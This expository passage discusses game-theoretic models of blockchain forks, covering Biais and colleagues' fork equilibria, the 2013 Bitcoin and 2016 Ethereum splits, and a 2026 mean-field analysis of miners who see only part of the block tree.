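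A fork can last because miners who have recently earned many coins on one branch want to keep it alive. Biais and colleagues give an example with five miners, where G(2) = 1.2, G(3) = 1.8 and G(4) = G(5) = 3. Suppose each miner expects to find four blocks before leaving, and the five miners found 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of the last ten blocks. The three miners with the fewest blocks go back ten blocks and start a new branch, while the other two stay on the original branch.

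If a miner on the old branch with three blocks at stake moved briefly to the new branch, the next block it found would be worth 1.8 instead of 1.2. But if it had to leave the game at that moment, its three old blocks would be worth nothing instead of 1.2 each, because only one miner would remain on the old branch. Finding a block is four times as likely as leaving, so the weighted gain from moving is 4 · 0.6 = 2.4 and the weighted loss is 3 · 1.2 = 3.6, and the miner stays. A miner on the new branch with two old blocks would lose 4 · 0.6 = 2.4 by going back and gain only 2 · 0.6 = 1.2. Neither type of miner wants to switch, so both branches survive.

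Real events have resembled both kinds of fork. In March 2013, a software error put Bitcoin miners running version 0.7 on a different branch from those running version 0.8. The 0.8 branch was longer, but after a discussion the large pool BTC Guild moved to the 0.7 branch, and the others followed. The miners took eight hours to agree. More than 24 blocks became worthless, including some of BTC Guild's, and the price of a bitcoin temporarily fell by a quarter. In 2016, the currency Ethereum split over whether to reverse a theft, and both branches still existed in 2018.

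Biais and colleagues proposed particular strategies and checked that no single deviation is profitable, so they did not need to find every equilibrium. This check is possible even though the tree has no size limit. It proves that forks can occur in equilibrium, but it does not show which equilibrium miners will play. G depends on the number of miners working on a chain, not on their computing power, so a pool with a third of the power counts the same as a tiny one.

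Biais and colleagues again found several equilibria when they allowed one miner to learn of a block late. In one, miners who see two branches of equal length keep working on their current branch until the other becomes longer, as Nakamoto had suggested. In another, all miners abandon the original branch as soon as a fork reaches the same length. To keep the proofs simple, Biais and colleagues assumed that such a delay happens only once.

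### Miners who see only part of the tree

In practice, blocks are often delayed, so miners have different views of the tree. Georghiades, Tanaka and Vishwanath (2026), in *Mean Field Analysis of Blockchain Systems*, dropped complete information and let each miner see only the blocks that have reached it. In most of their experiments, a block takes about a tenth as long to reach a miner as the network takes to find a new one, so the miner receives it before anyone finds the next with probability about 0.91.

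If there are 1,000 miners, the state would have to record which blocks each of them has received. Georghiades and colleagues avoid this with a mean-field approximation, which replaces the other miners with a probability distribution over the trees they might see. This is reasonable if there are many identical miners and none has much influence alone. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Assume that all other miners follow some rule, and compute how often a miner following it would see each possible part of the tree.
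2. Find one miner's best reply, which is a Markov decision problem.
3. Give this reply to all miners and start again, stopping when the rule no longer changes.

Georghiades and colleagues also keep the tree very small. A state records only the tree's shape, which blocks the miner has received and which it has found. When more than 99 per cent of the computing power works on one part of the tree, the model discards the rest and pays miners for the blocks that led there. If the tree would exceed five blocks before miners agree, the game starts again and nobody gets anything. This leaves 1,537 states, compared with 54,053 for a limit of seven blocks. Miners behaved nearly the same under limits from four to seven.

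The approximation reproduced a known formula for the share of blocks that end up on the longest chain, 1/(1 + αΔ), where α is the rate at which miners find blocks and Δ is the delay. With a block every ten minutes and a delay of one minute, the formula gives 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. The evidence for the agreement is a numerical comparison over a range of delays, although Georghiades and colleagues describe it as a proof.

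Testing all 1,152 possible rules for trees of up to four blocks showed that 150 are equilibria. Building on the longest chain is one of them, and it wastes fewer blocks than any other. In most of the rest, miners never agree, so nobody is ever paid, and no single miner can change that. The algorithm reached the longest-chain rule only when it started from a similar rule. With five blocks there would be 165,888,000 rules, too many to test.

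These equilibria are also only approximate best replies given what miners know. Each miner acts as though the blocks it has seen were the whole tree, ignoring any that might still be on their way. Georghiades and colleagues defend this assumption because real mining software works the same way.

Assuming identical small miners excludes the cases that Kiayias and colleagues worried about, because no miner is large enough to win a race and all of them publish blocks immediately. Georghiades and colleagues suggest giving one miner more power or letting it hide blocks. Their method would still find a more powerful miner's best reply to the others, but step 3 would no longer work, because a rule that suits the large miner need not suit the small ones.
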